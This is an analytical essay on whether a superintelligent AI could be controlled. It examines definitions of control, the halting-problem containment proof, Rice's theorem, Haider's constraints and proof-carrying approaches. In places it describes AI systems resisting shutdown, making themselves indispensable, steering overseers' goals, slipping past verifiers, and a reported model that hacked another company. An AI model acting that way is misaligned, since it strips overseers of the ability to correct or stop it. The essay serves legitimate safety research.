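# Whether Controlling a Smarter-than-Human System Is Possible Even in Principle

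## What would it mean to control a system smarter than its overseers?

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how people could direct, limit, correct and, if necessary, stop a machine more intelligent than they are. Alan Turing raised it in 1951, before the field had a name. Some researchers now hold that no method or amount of effort could solve it for a machine far above human ability. Others set that question aside and work on how to use the first very capable machines safely, even if those machines have goals their makers never intended. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "control" and "impossible".

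Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, said that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could converse with one another to sharpen their wits, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark of Turing's from 1951. Turing left open whether people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought that even if they could, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

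He also did not explain why a machine that surpassed humans would end up in control of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine pursuing a fixed objective will, even without malice, act in advance to secure it, for example by acquiring resources and defending itself against anyone who might interfere.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided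 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote this passage often drop the condition, as an extract published by Gizmodo points out. They also drop the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wanted the machine soon and hoped it would provide the method for controlling it. That hope is somewhat circular, because people could rely on the machine's advice about controlling it only if they already had grounds to think it docile, and by then they would have done most of the work of controlling it.

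### The vocabulary

Good's machine is close to what people now call superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has organised a petition to halt its development, uses a slightly stronger definition, under which the system must outperform "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, September 2026). No such system exists yet. Aguirre (2023) suggests in *Keep the Future Human* that one might, for example, operate hundreds of times faster than a person, hold enormous amounts of material in mind at once, or join with others into groups larger and more effective than any group of humans.

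Early transformative AI is well below this level. The term covers the first systems that can dramatically speed up research, including AI research, while their ability remains roughly human. The two levels differ in the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between a system and the people and trusted tools that oversee it. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. It might quickly take the world from the lower level to the higher one.

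A system is aligned if its own aims match what its developers or users intend. Containment restricts what the system can reach or do without changing its aims, for instance by cutting it off from networks or keeping the ability to turn off its power, as Turing suggested. Control includes containment and is harder to define than either alignment or containment.

### Two definitions of control

In most arguments about superintelligence, control means that people can reliably direct, limit, correct and stop a system, regardless of its own goals. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) divides "meaningful human control" into five requirements, all of which must be met: people must be able to understand the system (comprehensibility), change its goals (goal modification), prevent it from taking certain actions (behavioural boundaries), reverse particular decisions (decision override) and turn it off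 entirely (emergency shutdown).

Aguirre's list is demanding, and comprehensibility is perhaps its most contestable item. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, treats comprehension and control as separate human capabilities. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when people cannot understand the system or get instructions through to it. An opaque machine that people could still shut off would therefore count as controllable under the ARCHES definition but not under Aguirre's.

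In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that people who write about losing control of AI seldom define control. They propose that it is the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and then achieve them reliably. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. Winning a fair lottery does not count either, because no one can do it reliably. The definition does not mention control *over* anything. Their example is a farmer who has a good harvest but goes hungry because he or she cannot cook.

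The definitions can give very different answers about the same case. Suppose an engineer responsible for a city's water hands the network to a system much more capable than she is. She asks for clean water at steady pressure and a tolerable price, and the system reliably provides it. When she later asks for lower energy use, she gets that too. But she cannot follow the system's reasoning, and nobody can change the underlying aims that lead it to obey her. It runs on computers she has no access to, so she cannot confine it, overrule it or switch it off. On Aguirre's list she has no control at all. By the definition of Chin and colleagues she seems to be in control, since she sets attainable goals and reliably gets them. They accept this kind of result, and write that people might keep control of the things they care about without direct control over AI.

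Suppose she has everything on Aguirre's list, but over the years the city has let its pump crews go. She dislikes something in the system's plans and orders a shutdown. The system shuts down at once, and the water stops. She has perfect control of the system but no way to supply water without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same predicament in an organisation that retains the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. An agent could even cause this predicament while obeying every order to stop. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, points out that the agent need only make itself indispensable, because a vigilant person then has no reason to order a shutdown.

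The dispute over whether anyone could control a superintelligence is about the narrower sense of control, control over the system, and the wider sense depends on it more than first appears. The engineer who gets all the water she asks for achieves her goals *reliably* only if the system remains disposed to oblige her. If it has never had anything to gain by disappointing her, her good record is little evidence of what it will do when it does. Chin and colleagues in effect allow for this, since their requirements for being in control include the continuing ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and sufficient alignment between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

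Their definition does cover a case that a list of powers over a machine can miss, in which a system leads its overseers to want what it was going to do anyway and then complies with every request. Someone in the online discussion *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* worried that this would make the word "control" meaningless unless the machine could be forced to treat the human skull as a black box that it may not influence. Someone replied that control still means something, because an AI could refrain from trying to change a person's ultimate goals. A mild version of the problem is already familiar from social media. According to Russell, algorithms that choose content to maximize clicks over the long run learn to make users more predictable instead of merely serving their existing tastes. Those users can still switch the application off at any time, but they have less say in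 setting the goal.

The wider definition also makes loss of control much more common. Chin and colleagues count a court overwhelmed by AI-generated false evidence, or a journal overwhelmed by fake submissions, as losing some control, although no AI has gained any. This definition is useful for thinking about institutions, but the plentiful evidence of "loss of control" in this sense does little to show whether anyone could restrain a superintelligence.

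### Control and alignment

Aguirre complains that people constantly conflate control and alignment. In ordinary life, either can exist without the other. Guards control a prisoner who would leave if he could, even though he isn't aligned with them. A good surgeon is aligned with her patient even while the patient is unconscious and controls nothing.

Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of her company. If she sleeps for eight hours, four hundred hours of company time go by, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), retelling the story in *Import AI 435*, points out that the staff may mean well. They find ways around the executive because the work cannot wait for her, and authority gradually moves to wherever decisions get made, without anyone rebelling. Aguirre concludes that even if a superintelligence were perfectly aligned,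 the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make controlling it either impossible or meaningless.

Speed alone doesn't justify that conclusion, though. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of the fuel injector pump, which works far too fast for any person to supervise. Engineers routinely control it because they can write down in advance every situation in which the limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood take from classical control theory the general condition that controlling a system requires knowing the system and getting sufficient feedback from it. They use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for management, governance, and finding and repairing failures afterwards. They think present methods can't meet the condition for control when the range of situations is open-ended,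 as it is for a general AI system, and they consider it far from clear that anyone can ever control frontier AI robustly. This suggests that the executive struggles more because she has to make up the rules as the company goes along than because she is slow.

For the most capable systems, control and alignment may also differ little. A superintelligence that stays within limits it could overcome must have a reason to. If that reason is that it values doing so, then, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes, this restates the alignment problem without solving it. The two remain separate for weaker systems, because a system that cannot break its limits stays within them whatever it values.

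### What "impossible" might mean

People who say that controlling superintelligence is impossible may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Sometimes the claim concerns guarantees: no method can certify, for every possible system, whether that system is safe. Only a mathematical proof can establish this, because however many methods have failed, the next one might work. The proof only has to produce, for each proposed method, one system on which it fails, and that system can be contrived. So the proof tells us little about any particular machine, especially one designed to be easy to check. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a LessWrong post, examined two extreme arrangements and dismissed everything between them because it trades control against safety "without guaranteeing either". A reader correctly objected that the lack of a guarantee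 does not support the much stronger claim that nothing in between could work.

A different claim is that a much smarter opponent would defeat any safeguard people could devise. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects many statements of it. One is that humans control tigers by being smarter, and that we might lose our position if we were no longer the smartest. Another is that such machines are smarter than us by definition and that we "therefore" could not control them. The tiger analogy proves nothing by itself. The second argument needs the further premise that the smarter side wins whatever position it starts from, which does not follow from any definition of intelligence. Aguirre asserts something close to this premise when calling control inherently adversarial and a losing proposition "regardless of initial constraints". A single safeguard shown to hold however large the capability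 gap would refute it. To support it, one would want to know how often safeguards hold as the gap widens, how much the weaker side gains from designing them, and why results from gaps that researchers can test should carry over to gaps that they cannot.

Another claim is that control will not be ready in time, which grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a solution exists. Supporting this claim requires evidence about when superintelligence might arrive and how long the work on control would take. CBS News found a range of opinion on the arrival date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it one to ten years away and says that the industry has "no remotely adequate plan", while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Max Tegmark of MIT thinks it well over 50 percent likely that people will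 lose control within a few decades if the race continues unfettered. None of them estimates how long it would take to make control ready. The article also mentions the recent incident in which a model that OpenAI was testing went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This is evidence about readiness because it shows that containment as a leading developer practised it in 2026 could fail against a system short of superintelligence, though it does not show that better containment would have failed too.

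An author can hold more than one of these claims at once, and it is easy to slide between them. Aguirre calls superintelligence on the current track "fundamentally uncontrollable", but allows that a technical route to a controlled one might exist in theory, through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and extend gradually. He says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. Taken literally, this concession gives up the claim that control is impossible in principle. His remaining claims are that a much stronger opponent would defeat the control systems now in prospect, and that we are far closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it. Both would be alarming if true, but better engineering or more time could in principle solve these problems, whereas neither could overcome a proof that control is impossible.

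The AI control agenda, a research programme that seeks to make early transformative AI safe to use even if it is misaligned and tries to subvert its safeguards, need not conflict with the impossibility arguments. The agenda concerns systems of roughly human ability, while the arguments that a smarter opponent must win concern systems far beyond that. Safeguards might work while the capability gap is small and fail when it is large, in which case both sides would be right about the systems they have in mind. A proof that no method works for every possible system is also compatible with the agenda, which has to deal only with the particular systems that developers build. The agenda and the impossibility arguments would conflict if someone claimed that the agenda's safeguards keep working however large the gap becomes, or if safeguards turned out to fail at a gap so small that early transformative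 AI is already past it.

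## Does the halting problem show that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

The best-known attempt at a proof comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer given unlimited time and memory. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because it would require solving the halting problem, which no program can solve, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. The paper was posted as a preprint in July 2016 and received a lot of press attention after a journal published it in January 2021. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of the researchers, headed its announcement *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The central theorem is correct and its proof is short, but the theorem establishes much less than either title suggests.

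### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops, and some programs never do. For example, a program could check each even number from four upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever. Running the program could show that it halts but not that it never will, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

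The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would halt on that input. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure can always finish and answer it correctly in every case. Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that halting is undecidable.

The usual textbook proof, a little simpler than Turing's own, starts from the assumption that someone has written a procedure, Halt, that correctly determines whether any program halts on a given input. A programmer could then use Halt inside another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If Halt returns "yes", Contrary loops forever, and if Halt returns "no", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text,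 it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong whichever answer it returns. The same method works against any candidate for Halt, so every candidate fails on at least one program.

Contrary is an ordinary program, not a paradox. Once somebody proposes a definite candidate for Halt, Contrary either stops or doesn't, and a different procedure could get it right, though that procedure would fail on the Contrary built from it. Some people feel that the proof is a cheat. One commenter in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* complains that it handicaps the solver by never letting it solve paradoxes.

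### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a machine that runs a program R on the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to the output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a component, Harm, that correctly determines whether running R on D would harm anyone. They assume a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to use.

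They then show that Harm cannot exist. Suppose it does. For any program T and input I, we can write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people. Running T harms nobody, since it is only a computation inside a machine, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T halts. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, Harm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

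If T is the Goldbach search and the harmful act is opening a dam, the program opens the dam only if it finds a counterexample. A checker that correctly declared this program safe would also settle Goldbach's conjecture. Manuel Alfonseca told Motherboard (2016) that this kind of reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another, is standard in theoretical computer science.

A checker could instead simulate the program and wait for harm. In this idealised setting, it would eventually catch every harmful program, but it could never confirm that a harmless program was safe if that program ran forever. Iyad Rahwan, another co-author, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, you would not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI.

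### Rice's theorem and recognising superintelligence

The argument would apply equally to many properties other than harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021 by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Harmfulness is such a property if it depends on outputs alone, and so is accepting exactly one password. According to Motherboard, a team concluded in 2014 that no algorithm could correctly predict whether another algorithm would act morally.

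Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They reason that some programs display superintelligence and others don't, so the problem of deciding whether a machine does is undecidable too.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that they state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer on which the theory rests. Having exactly ten internal states is a non-trivial property, since some Turing machines have it and others don't, but you can check it by counting. The theorem covers only what a machine computes, not how it does so or how long it takes. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, people would have thought it less intelligent,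 and a superintelligence has to beat humans even at bullet chess, where players have hardly any time to think. If intelligence does depend on speed, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and whether it is decidable remains an open question. It might still be undecidable, since Fox also proves that some properties the theorem doesn't cover are undecidable.

Chess offers a simpler reason not to worry much about this claim. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program plays winning chess, but people still found out that chess programs had overtaken the world champion from the games the programs won.

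Fox makes the same objection about containment, less successfully. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then produce an innocent output, so whether it leaks depends on how it works as well as on what it computes. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem leaves open whether containment is decidable. It does, but the HaltHarm argument never relied on that theorem. A program that runs T without leaking anything and then prints the secret is contained, in Fox's sense, exactly if T never halts, so containment is undecidable on Fox's definition as well.

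### What the proof leaves open

All these results concern a single procedure that has to be right about every program, so they don't prevent anyone from being right about a particular one. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is quite predictable. Engineers have gone much further and verified that an operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, by one of the response's co-authors, says more bluntly that the reasoning proves too much, because it would imply that we cannot show anything about any program.

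Alfonseca and his co-authors try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and that its language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. Predicting the superintelligence would then require predicting every program it might run.

But a machine can run any program without letting that program determine whether the machine does harm. Imagine a machine that runs whatever you type in and shows a green light until the program stops. Nobody can predict in general when the light will go out, but anyone who reads the machine's code can see that it will never open a dam, because nothing in the code connects your program to one. CSER similarly replies that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and that a useful AI would have little reason to execute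 them, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This reply may overlook that an AI that writes and runs its own code will execute programs no engineer has looked at. CSER does accept that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk, but that difficulty comes from complexity and would remain even if every program halted.

The proof also treats containment purely as forecasting, with a controller that consults Harm and then either runs R or disables it. Containment in the ordinary sense often needs no forecast. HaltHarm itself is easy to contain, whether or not T halts. You can cut the power if it reaches its second instruction, or never connect it to the dam. Watching for real harm may be very hard, because it doesn't come as a labelled instruction and a capable system might cause it through steps that each look innocent,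 but these difficulties have nothing to do with the halting problem.

The argument also doesn't depend on R being clever, since HaltHarm has only two lines. The paper's formal definition of a superintelligent machine requires only that it be programmable, act on the world and be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop that controls a garage door meets this definition. Synced (2021) reports that Alfonseca extends the conclusion to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines about as intelligent as people across many fields, but the same logic would also apply to the laptop. The theorem is therefore no reason to think a superintelligence would be harder to contain than the software people already use.

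Alfonseca and colleagues come close to conceding this at the end of their paper. They write that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour harder to anticipate. But they say that computability theory cannot settle whether it would be justified, which is surely what most readers of the title wanted to know.

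They argue that restricting the programs won't help, because formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They say a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a Turing-complete language, in which one can write any program, and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because programmers routinely write predictable programs in Turing-complete languages. The breadth of the input does make verification difficult for engineers, but undecidability doesn't settle whether they can do it.

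The busy beaver example in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained", meant to show how hard the problem is in practice, is also out of date. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols behind among all machines with the same number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. The record-holder with five states writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and when the paper came out, nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines ever halt. "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" argues that if machines this small are hard to analyze, a superintelligence with an arbitrarily large number of states must be harder. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining machines and proved that the record cannot be beaten, though there is still no procedure that works for every number of states. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty.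 Those 40 machines were hard because they were the strangest of an enormous number of candidates, whereas engineers can write a large program so that each part is easy to check.

Alfonseca and his coauthors seem not to have answered CSER in print. The nearest thing to a reply is from July 2016, when Motherboard suggested that people might still make an algorithm behave properly from the start, even if no algorithm can predict what another will do. Alfonseca thought nobody could realistically guarantee that such a machine, if it could exist at all, would never hurt people. He may be right, but his theorem doesn't support this claim, because it is about judging arbitrary machines and the suggestion was to design a safe one.

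### Haider's five constraints

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider combines the HaltHarm argument with four others and concludes that complete control of AGI or superintelligence is unattainable. The HaltHarm argument is the paper's incomputability constraint, and the other four constraints are incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability and incorrigibility.

Incompleteness is meant to follow from Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently powerful consistent formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Haider likens these to the command "Disobey this order", which a machine cannot obey without disobeying. A soldier can't obey it either, but armies can still control their soldiers. To control a machine, people need it to follow the orders that make sense.

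The argument from unverifiability is stronger. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness, meaning that everything it proves is true. Haider applies this to an imaginary AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and which has to design a more powerful successor. It cannot prove within its own weaker system that the successor's reasoning is reliable. This is an obstacle for an AI that relies on proof alone to build successors. It is much less of an obstacle to proving that a particular program never does a particular thing, since mathematicians routinely prove theorems from axioms whose soundness they take on trust.

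The other two constraints aren't theorems about machines. Indeterminacy is the problem that values can't be derived from facts alone and that no set of rules seems to capture moral judgement. Haider's example is a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and endanger its passengers. Such cases make it hard to specify a machine's goals, but containing a machine doesn't require a theory of ethics. The case for incorrigibility, a system's refusal to accept correction or shutdown, rests partly on simulations and mathematical models in which agents with badly designed rewards ignore a shutdown command. These are good evidence that certain designs fail, but not that every design must fail.

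The argument also depends heavily on Haider's definition of complete control, which is the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. The requirement of full prediction is almost enough on its own to rule out complete control of a smarter machine. If you could predict, without running it, every move of a chess program that plays better than you do, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it does. So nobody can fully predict a machine that is smarter than they are, and by this definition nobody completely controls one. By the same definition, nobody completely controls a chess program on their phone that beats them, although they can set its level, limit its thinking time and switch it off. Full prediction isn't enough for control either, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can do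 nothing about it.

An overseer needs a few narrow predictions, for instance that the program will make only legal moves and will close when told to, and these can hold even if the overseer can't predict any of the moves. Safety in all possible scenarios is closer to what people worry about, but no bridge or medicine meets that standard. Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and working on monitoring, human oversight and imperfect safeguards instead. This is sensible advice, and it assumes that partial control is both possible and worth having.

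### Living without a perfect checker

No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. A superintelligent inspector wouldn't help, because the proof applies no matter who wrote the procedure. Fox argues from physics that no machine, however intelligent, could compute something that a Turing machine cannot. So even if the first very intelligent machine tells people how to keep it under control, as I. J. Good hoped, it cannot give them a universal harm detector.

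Anyone who wants a checker must therefore give something up. Developers can restrict which systems they run, for instance to designs made simple enough to verify. They can have the checker reject everything it cannot clear, which blocks all harmful systems but also some harmless ones. Programming languages already do this with halting. A commenter in *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* mentions Coq, which accepts a program only if it can establish that the program will halt, and so rejects some programs that would have halted. A third option is to accept a checker that occasionally passes a harmful system.

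Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case we would have to live with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive", a claim not found in their 2016 preprint. They don't mention that every error could be the rejection of a safe system. A checker that rejects everything never lets a harmful system through, so the important question is how many useful systems a less strict checker could approve. A low error rate across programs in general would also give little reassurance about a particular system if training, or the system's own efforts, had made it especially good at fooling the checker.

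Developers have a large advantage because they choose what to build. Stuart Russell, quoted by Fox, says that if we had to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it, "we would be toast", with about as much chance as against a machine from outer space. Fox worries that present methods are moving in that direction, because they produce powerful models whose workings even their makers barely understand. A developer who trains such a model before asking whether it is safe loses much of the advantage of choosing what to build.

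## Can a particular powerful system be proved safe?

The halting problem rules out a checker that is right about every program. But a developer only has to be right about one program, and can write it so that its safety can be proved. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this for very capable AI. Such proofs remain possible for systems designed from the start to be checked, despite some theorems from 2026 that may seem to rule them out. A harder problem is that a proof applies to a mathematical description of a machine and its surroundings, and no proof can establish that the description matches reality.

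### Rejecting whatever the checker cannot clear

A checker is sound if it never approves a harmful program, and complete if it approves every harmless one. No checker that always finishes can be both, so engineers who care about safety usually keep soundness and give up completeness. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The eBPF verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

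The program described earlier searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a dam if it finds one. The obvious check, running it for a while with the dam disconnected, gives only weak evidence that it is safe. Pérez-Acle did the equivalent for up to a million steps, and the program passed every time. But another of his test programs, which looks for a square number of at least one million, would pass a test of 1,000 steps and then misbehave at step 1,001.

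A crude but sound checker could approve only programs that contain no instruction to open the dam. It would reject the Goldbach program after reading it once. A more sophisticated checker could accept any program that comes with a valid proof of its harmlessness, but it would have to reject this one until somebody proves Goldbach's conjecture. The program may well be harmless, since nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. If it is, both checkers reject a harmless program, as any sound checker sometimes must.

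The developer can respond by changing the program. If the search stops at two million, you can prove the program safe by running it to the end. If the program prints the counterexample instead of opening the dam, it is still as useful to a mathematician, and it passes even the crude checker. It is much less clear whether a powerful AI system can be rewritten so easily.

### Designs that come with a proof

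In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Any system built this way also provably has the property.

They apply the idea to neural networks. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input, so it always halts. If every input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. In principle, one could run the network on all of them and have a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable, check each result. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is impractical. A hundred characters of text at eight bits each allow 2⁸⁰⁰ inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable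 universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system operates. If the judge approves the network's output, the output goes through. If not, the system sends a stock reply that the judge is known to accept. The combined system never emits anything the judge disapproves of, whatever the network was trying to do. This is a form of containment, because the network's own aims don't change, although they call the combined system aligned. The whole difficulty now lies in the judge, and they say that defining it is the main practical problem.

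Safety is harder to prove for an AI agent, which typically runs a network repeatedly and acts on the world between runs. Each run halts, but the agent might not, and a judge that inspects single outputs might miss a harmful plan made of individually acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues want a guarantee that the whole agent halts. One way to get it is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another is to give the agent the utility U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward.

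The counter is much better than the penalty. A penalty makes an agent stop only if the agent really pursues the utility its developers specified, and Melo and colleagues are trying to make it possible to determine whether it does. They also state clearly that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned. Even then, there could be far too much to check. They suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰ as tractable, but a computer making a billion checks a second would need about 38 million years to make that many.

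In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro avoid exhaustive checking by using proofs, which can be very hard to find but are easy to check. A checker for MetaMath, a formal system that covers mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small trusted checker could verify the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with such a proof, called proof-carrying code. People would control the specification, with AI assistance, and the AI would never write the checker.

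Requiring a proof of safety is probably the best candidate for a safeguard that holds however large the capability gap becomes. Even a superintelligence can't give a valid proof that seven is even, because, as Tegmark and Omohundro put it, however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". It might give a valid proof of something that people wrongly took to mean "safe", but that would be a fault in the specification, which a better proof checker wouldn't fix.

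"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that AGI can be controlled only if it is built from systems that are proved safe. The paper cites Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. It reasons that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful enough AI may find it. But the proof that exists might be a list of every state the machine can reach, too long for anyone to write down. Engineers who look for a proof and don't find one therefore learn very little about whether the system is safe. A proof is still worth wanting because it provides a guarantee, but a system without a known proof could also be safe.

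*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, each with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model need only cover the effects that matter to the specification, but where feasible it should allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

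For example, the world model for a delivery robot might let every pedestrian dart in any direction at running speed. Real pedestrians rarely do, but a robot that provably avoids these imaginary ones will avoid real ones too. The drawback, as with a sound but incomplete checker, is that the robot may not move through a crowd it could have crossed safely.

### What the 2026 theorems rule out

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. It has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem assumes that the programs can express any computation and run for as long as they like, and that the rules concern only visible behaviour. It covers the requirements that a program never perform a forbidden action, never let its output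 depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. For each requirement, no pair of rulebooks classifies every program correctly. For forbidden actions, this repeats the HaltHarm result, since someone watching a program run would eventually see any violation, but no rulebook can clear every harmless program. For secrets and answers, no rulebook can clear every compliant program, and none can confirm every violation.

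The proof also shows how to write a harmless program that a given sound rulebook cannot permit. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and if it finds any, it opens a safe, which is forbidden. A sound rulebook can't permit this program, because the program would then find the evidence and open the safe. So the search never succeeds, and the program is harmless because the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

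A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that is always right needs essentially the whole time limit to check some programs, so in the worst case, reading the code in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the forbidden action has no effect.

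Such awkward programs seem to be rare unless someone is trying to write one. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, and about 1.6 percent of them performed the forbidden action. Among the programs whose behaviour he could settle, a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe one. These results offer little reassurance about programs written by an AI that is trying to get past the gatekeeper, since it wouldn't choose them at random. But a sound gatekeeper still works if awkward programs are common, because it rejects them, and the only loss is whatever use they might have had.

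In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But he argues that for some specifications this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. He also argues that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite configurations, and that an AGI needs this stronger guarantee because it will keep modifying itself.

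Developers could instead check each new version before it runs, or allow only changes that preserve the proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers these options but counts them as sacrifices, and concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow from his theorem. A program that gives itself a new greeting every night, and changes nothing else in its code, never stops changing its behaviour, yet one short proof could show that every version is safe. The theorem shows that no single algorithm can decide for all systems whether a change preserves safety, which is compatible with proving this program and many others safe.

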